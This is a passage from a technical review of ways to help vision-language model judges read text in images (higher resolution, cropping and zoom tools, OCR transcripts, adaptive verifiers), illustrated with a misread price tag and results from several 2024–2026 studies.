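Open-ended answers are hard to check even when the text in the image is known. In the toy-shop example, a program with the correct prices could flag 28.86 in the student's working. If the student wrote only "$43.06", there would be no price to compare with the tag. The program could check the total against a known answer, but it would then also reject answers in which every tag was read correctly but the reasoning was wrong, such as the $46.21 answer. A program that compares strings also can't grade whether an explanation is clear or relevant, so developers who care about those qualities still need a judge.

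## Giving the judge an OCR transcript, a closer crop or more pixels

A developer who still needs a judge can try to help it read by giving it a sharper image, a close-up of the disputed text, or a transcript from a separate OCR system. Researchers have tested all three aids, but mostly on models that answer questions or transcribe pages, which have to find the text to do their task. A judge is already given an answer and may never look at the text, so an aid that improves answers could improve verdicts less.

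### More pixels

Take a price of 28.88 in 10-point type on an A4 page. In a typical typeface, a digit is a little over half as wide as the type size, and a decimal point about a quarter as wide. The encoder described earlier cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and joins each block of four into a token. At two common resolutions, measured in pixels per inch (PPI), that gives:

| | 72 PPI | 300 PPI |
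|---|---|---|
| Whole page | 595 × 841 pixels | 2,481 × 3,507 pixels |
| Price | 25 × 10 pixels | 104 × 42 pixels |
| Area of the price in patches | 1 | 17 |
| Area of the price in tokens | 0.24 | about 4 |
| Tokens for the whole page | about 490 | about 8,500 |

At 72 PPI, the price takes up a quarter of a token and its surroundings fill the rest, while at 300 PPI the price takes up about one token per digit.

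A sharper scan only helps if the model receives the page at full size. Gemini's current default allows at most 1,120 tokens per image, so a price that covers about 0.05% of the page gets little more than half a token, however sharp the scan is.

Clavié and Brand (2025), in *TIL*, introduced ReadBench, which turns the passages or answer options of text benchmarks into page images and leaves the questions as text. Before running the full benchmark, they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash at several resolutions and found that it did about equally well at 72 and 300 PPI. The service may have shrunk the larger pages. The task could also explain the result, because a model can often answer a question about a passage after misreading a few letters, whereas a judge checking a price needs every digit.

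But larger images brought no clear gain in one study of transcription, where every character counts. Rangapur and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 30,000 pages, once with images 1,024 pixels on the long side and once with 1,536. The larger images had 2.25 times as many tokens, but on two of the three benchmarks no score changed by more than 0.01. On the third, scores rose by 0.8 points on table tests and fell by 1.5 on mathematics tests.

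The resolution of the test pages mattered much more. Shrinking them from about 1,650 pixels to 1,024 lowered the ParseBench score from 0.83 to 0.75 for the model trained on larger images, and from 0.84 to 0.76 for the other model. A developer might therefore improve an existing judge by giving it larger images, without retraining it.

Another of their experiments suggests that the loss occurs before the image tokens reach the language part of the model. When they replaced the tokens from degraded pages with tokens from clean copies, all of the lost quality came back.

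Dense tables also leave the model with fewer tokens per cell. On ParseBench pages with up to 100 table cells, the model had a median of 63 tokens per cell and an average table score of 0.96. On the 13 pages with more than 1,000 cells, the median was 1.1 tokens per cell and the average score was 0.59. Six of those 13 transcripts also ended abnormally, so small type isn't the only reason for the lower score.

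More pixels help when characters are too small to tell apart, such as an 8 and a 6 on a distant price tag. If the camera never captured the difference, enlarging the photograph can give the model more tokens but can't restore the missing detail. Extra pixels also probably won't help much when a model turns a legible "prbolem" into "problem" or hasn't learned the script. In the tests of rare writing systems, models failed even on text 48 pixels tall.

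### Cropping and zooming

To zoom in, a model writes the coordinates of a box around part of the image. A program cuts that region out of the original, usually enlarges it, and adds it to the conversation as a new image. The model can then answer or specify another crop.

If a service shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, digits 20 pixels tall become 5 pixels tall. A crop from the original keeps them at 20. Cropping also removes the surroundings, which can help even when the text was already legible. In the test with misspelled signs, GPT-5.2 restored the usual spelling much less often without the surrounding scene.

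However, the crop has to contain the text. *InCue* (2026) compares ways of choosing a crop on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs. With a half-image window, the four methods included the target for only 68.1% to 83.2% of the questions.

*Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) describes a model that saw a shrunken image but received its crops at high resolution. Training that rewarded only correct answers encouraged the model to draw larger and larger crop boxes, which brought in irrelevant material and required more computation. The researchers added a reward for matching boxes that people had drawn around the relevant region.

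### How much of the gain comes from the tool?

Models that learn to zoom usually score higher afterwards, but the training could have improved them even without the tool. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been trained with this tool before, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. The training used GRPO on about 15,000 questions and rewarded correct final answers. At 21 points in training, they tested each model with and without the tool on six benchmarks of high-resolution images.

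The benefit of the tool at any point is the score with it minus the score without it. This means that

change in score with the tool = change in score without it + change in the tool's benefit

Ma and colleagues added up the size of each change over the whole of training, ignoring its sign. The tool's share was

tool share = total change in benefit / (total change without the tool + total change in benefit)

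The zoom tool accounted for 0.30 of the change for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so most of the change appeared even when the models couldn't zoom. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's benefit shrank during training because the model's scores improved faster without the tool than with it. When the researchers trained both models without the tool, their final scores on tests without it were almost the same as those of the models trained with it (64.4% and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, 67.8% and 68.1% for Qwen3-VL).

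Offering the tool can also do harm. Before training, it raised Qwen3-VL's average from 53.0% to 61.2% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL's from 48.4% to 42.2%. Just describing the tool in the prompt while forbidding its use lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 5.8 points and Qwen3-VL's by 13.0. Training mainly reduced this harm and did little to help the models correct the hardest cases.

Ma and colleagues then looked at 370 questions from three of the benchmarks that Qwen2.5-VL had failed without the tool both before and after training, and still failed with it. In 271 cases, the model never zoomed. The researchers examined 100 of these and judged that it should have zoomed in 82. In the other 99 cases it did zoom, with these results:

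- 52 crops showed the wrong place
- 37 crops showed enough to answer the question, but the answer was still wrong
- 10 crops showed the right place, but the detail was still too hard to make out

If the sample of 100 is representative, the model should have zoomed but didn't in about 222 cases. Counting the 52 wrong crops as well, the model didn't look in the right place in about three-quarters of these failures. A judge with a zoom tool could fail the same way, and it has even less reason to look because the answer it is grading may seem complete.

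In *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, Helm and Gurevych (2026) also found that most of the gain from training didn't depend on the zoom tool. Their untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 57.6% over four benchmarks without zooming and only 13.2% with it. Training without the tool raised the average to 72.6%. Their best version, trained with the tool, reached 74.0% without zooming and 77.1% with it.

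Their method rewards a crop only if the model's next step depends on it. After a correct answer, a program makes a second crop that is nearby but wrong. If *P* is the probability of the text the model wrote after the real crop, and *P*′ is the probability of the same text after the wrong one, the basic reward is

log(2*P* / (*P* + *P*′))

If the crop makes no difference, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero. If the text would be almost impossible after the wrong crop, the reward approaches log 2, or about 0.69. A similar reward might discourage a judge from zooming in on the price tag and then ignoring it.

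These benchmarks include few tests of reading alone, so the results may not carry over to misread digits. Helm and Gurevych note that zooming doesn't help on InfographicVQA, a set of questions about text-heavy infographics. They suggest that the images are too small to need it, or that the relevant part is too easy to find.

### Checking the crop

Models sometimes zoom in on the wrong place and still give the right answer. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, tried to prevent this by having a model check its own crops:

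1. The model writes code that crops or otherwise alters the image.
2. A second copy of the model sees only the question and the resulting picture. It decides whether the picture shows what the question asks about, and gives a reason.
3. If the picture is relevant, the first copy receives both the picture and the verdict. Otherwise, it receives only the verdict and the reason, and can try again or go back to the full image.

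The same verdicts feed into the training reward:

tool reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

The tool reward has a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method averaged 79.4% on three benchmarks of fine visual detail. Removing the verdicts from both the conversation and the reward lowered the average to 76.1%. The verdicts had a much larger effect on how helpful the crops were. On HR-Bench 8K, which has the largest images of the three, a separate model checked the correct answers that involved a crop or other altered picture. It found a helpful picture in 53.1% of them with the full method and in 4.6% without the verdicts.

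So when this check was absent, the model reached most of its correct answers without useful crops. A log showing that a judge zoomed in is therefore poor evidence that the judge checked the disputed text.

FaithEyes comes close to a judge that uses tools, but its second copy of the model grades whether a picture is relevant rather than whether the text in it was read correctly. A clear crop of the toy-shop tag would pass even if the model then read it as 28.86. Asking the second copy to read the tag as well might only repeat the mistake, because both copies have the same weights.

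### Adding an OCR transcript

A transcript gives the model the text of the image as ordinary tokens. *LLaVA-Read* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early model built around this idea. A conventional OCR system finds the words and their positions. A program then sorts the words into rows, spaces them according to the gaps between them, and puts the result in the prompt, so the text roughly keeps the page's layout. In the paper's tests, OCR was better than the vision encoders of the time at reading large blocks of text, but worse at short words and phrases.

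Newer models don't always benefit. Basem and Christlein (2026), in *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, added transcripts to exam questions that contained diagrams, formulas and tables. The open questions used COMET, a learned measure of how closely an answer matches the reference in meaning:

| Model | Questions | Measure | Image only | Image and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
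| Qwen3-VL-32B | 528 open | COMET | 0.627 | 0.608 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 528 open | COMET | 0.609 | 0.604 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,117 multiple-choice | accuracy | 68.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,117 multiple-choice | accuracy | 57.7% | 51.0% |

The differences on open questions are small, and the smaller one could be noise, but the losses on multiple-choice questions are too large to be noise. Basem and Christlein think these models already read most of the text, and that the transcripts added a worse version of it, with duplicated fragments, broken formulas and lines in the wrong order. They didn't try a corrected transcript, which would have tested this explanation.

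Their prompts instructed the models to use the transcript only as supporting evidence and to trust the image if the two conflicted. Scores still fell, so such an instruction may not protect a judge from a bad transcript.

In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with long documents. They gave Qwen3-VL-2B images of 16 pages, which almost always included the page with the answer, and tested it with and without OCR text from the same pages. The text raised accuracy from 35.0% to 50.6% on questions that needed one passage, and from 15.3% to 28.7% on questions that needed two. Replacing the OCR text with exact text from the PDF files roughly doubled the gains.

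The model had trouble finding the passage rather than reading it. When Xia and colleagues added crops of the relevant passages instead of their text, the crops gave 87% to 92% of the gain that the text had given, even though they showed no extra detail. Drawing red boxes around the passages on the full pages gave none of it. This suggests that a judge would do better with a crop of the price tag than with an arrow pointing to it.

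On another benchmark, adding extracted text raised accuracy by 8.5 points when the answer was in ordinary text but lowered it by 4.6 points when the answer was in a chart or figure. That would help explain the losses on exam questions, where a plain transcript loses the arrangement of a diagram. A transcript also can't replace the image. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) finds that inputs with images did better than text alone on two collections of documents, though some of the difference may come from OCR errors.

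A model can even benefit from its own transcript. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested whether four models could identify what an edit to the text in an image would have to take into account. Adding GPT-4o's list of all the visible text, with its location and context, to the prompt raised the share of requirements the models found by an average of 27 percentage points over 50 cases. GPT-4o itself gained the most, 39 points. It could evidently read much of the text but hadn't used it when it saw only the image. A judge that neglects the image might similarly benefit from writing out the text before it grades.

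### When the transcript and the image disagree

Suppose the student writes 28.86, the tag reads 28.88, and the judge has both the image and a transcript. Its verdict depends on which one it trusts:

| Judge's own reading | Transcript | If it trusts the image | If it trusts the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.88 | 28.88 | rejects the error | rejects the error |
| 28.86 | 28.88 | accepts the error | rejects the error |
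| 28.88 | 28.86 | rejects the error | accepts the error |
| 28.86 | 28.86 | accepts the error | accepts the error |

Telling the judge to trust the image over the transcript makes the transcript useless in the second row, where the judge most needs it, but telling it to trust the transcript instead causes an error in the third row.

The probability model gives a way to choose. Suppose the judge reads the tag correctly with probability 0.6, shares the student's misreading with probability 0.3, and has no usable reading otherwise. The difference that drives training, *c* − *s*, is then 0.3. Now add a transcript that is correct with probability 0.8 and contains 28.86 with probability 0.05, independently of the judge. If the judge uses it only when it has no reading of its own, then

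*c* − *s* = (0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8) − (0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.375

If the judge always relies on the transcript, the difference is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75.

If the transcript is worse, correct with probability 0.4 and containing 28.86 with probability 0.2, relying on it gives only 0.2, while using it just to fill gaps gives 0.32. A developer would therefore need to measure both error rates on the kind of image the judge will see, because OCR that is excellent on a scanned invoice may be poor on a photograph of a shop.

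The calculation also assumes independent errors. If a vision-language model similar to the judge wrote the transcript, the case in the last row of the table, where the transcript confirms the judge's misreading, becomes more common. A disagreement between the transcript and the judge's reading is still useful even if the judge can't settle it, since a program could detect it and request a close-up or leave the example out of training.

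### Choosing a check to suit the image

No single aid suits both a printed page and a diagram, so a system could choose its checks case by case. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier called Argos that does this. A model uses descriptions of the available scoring functions and their limitations to select which ones to apply to each answer.

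The students in Argos mark points on the image as they reason. In photographs, an object detector finds the named object, a second model traces its outline, and a point counts as correct if it falls inside the outline. The detector may not work well on charts and maps, so Argos uses a model trained to point at things for those images. Another model scores how well the student's reasoning supports its answer.

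Argos also compares the final answer with a known correct one. It uses exact matching for multiple-choice and short text answers, a language model for longer ones, and a 5% tolerance for decimal numbers. If the answer score is below a threshold, that score is the student's whole reward, so good reasoning can't raise the reward for a wrong answer. Above the threshold, the reward is a weighted average that includes the scores for points and reasoning.

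Whether a misread price passes depends on the function used to check it. If the correct price is $28.88, a 5% tolerance, as in the chart-editing tests, accepts $28.86 and any other price from $27.44 to $30.32. Exact matching would reject every price except $28.88. A verifier that checks printed text therefore has to treat "28.88" as a string to copy rather than a quantity to estimate.

Tan and colleagues designed Argos so that developers can add other models to it. An OCR reader for printed text would be a natural addition, but the published version doesn't have one. Argos also relies on known answers for its main score, so it doesn't solve the problem of grading without them.

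### Matching the aid to the failure

The aids differ in which of the judge's failures they could correct:

| Aid | Judge shares the misreading | Judge reads correctly but doesn't lower the score | Judge never checks the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pixels | helps if the characters were too small | no help | no help |
| Zoom tool | helps if the judge crops the right place | no help | helps only if the judge decides to zoom |
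| Crop supplied by a program | helps with small text and misleading surroundings | no help | may draw attention to the text |
| OCR transcript | helps if it is correct and the judge trusts it | no help | may draw attention to the text |
| Exact comparison with known text | catches the error | catches the error | catches the error |

The entries for the first four aids are inferences from other tasks. No study appears to have measured how often a judge accepts misread text before and after receiving a sharper image, a crop or a transcript.

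A transcript alone probably won't be enough. The closest evidence comes from Khan and colleagues' planted-error tests, where judges with the correct answer in the prompt still missed about one error in five on average. Most of those errors didn't involve text, but a reference answer is more useful than a raw transcript because it contains the correct version of the exact detail in dispute.
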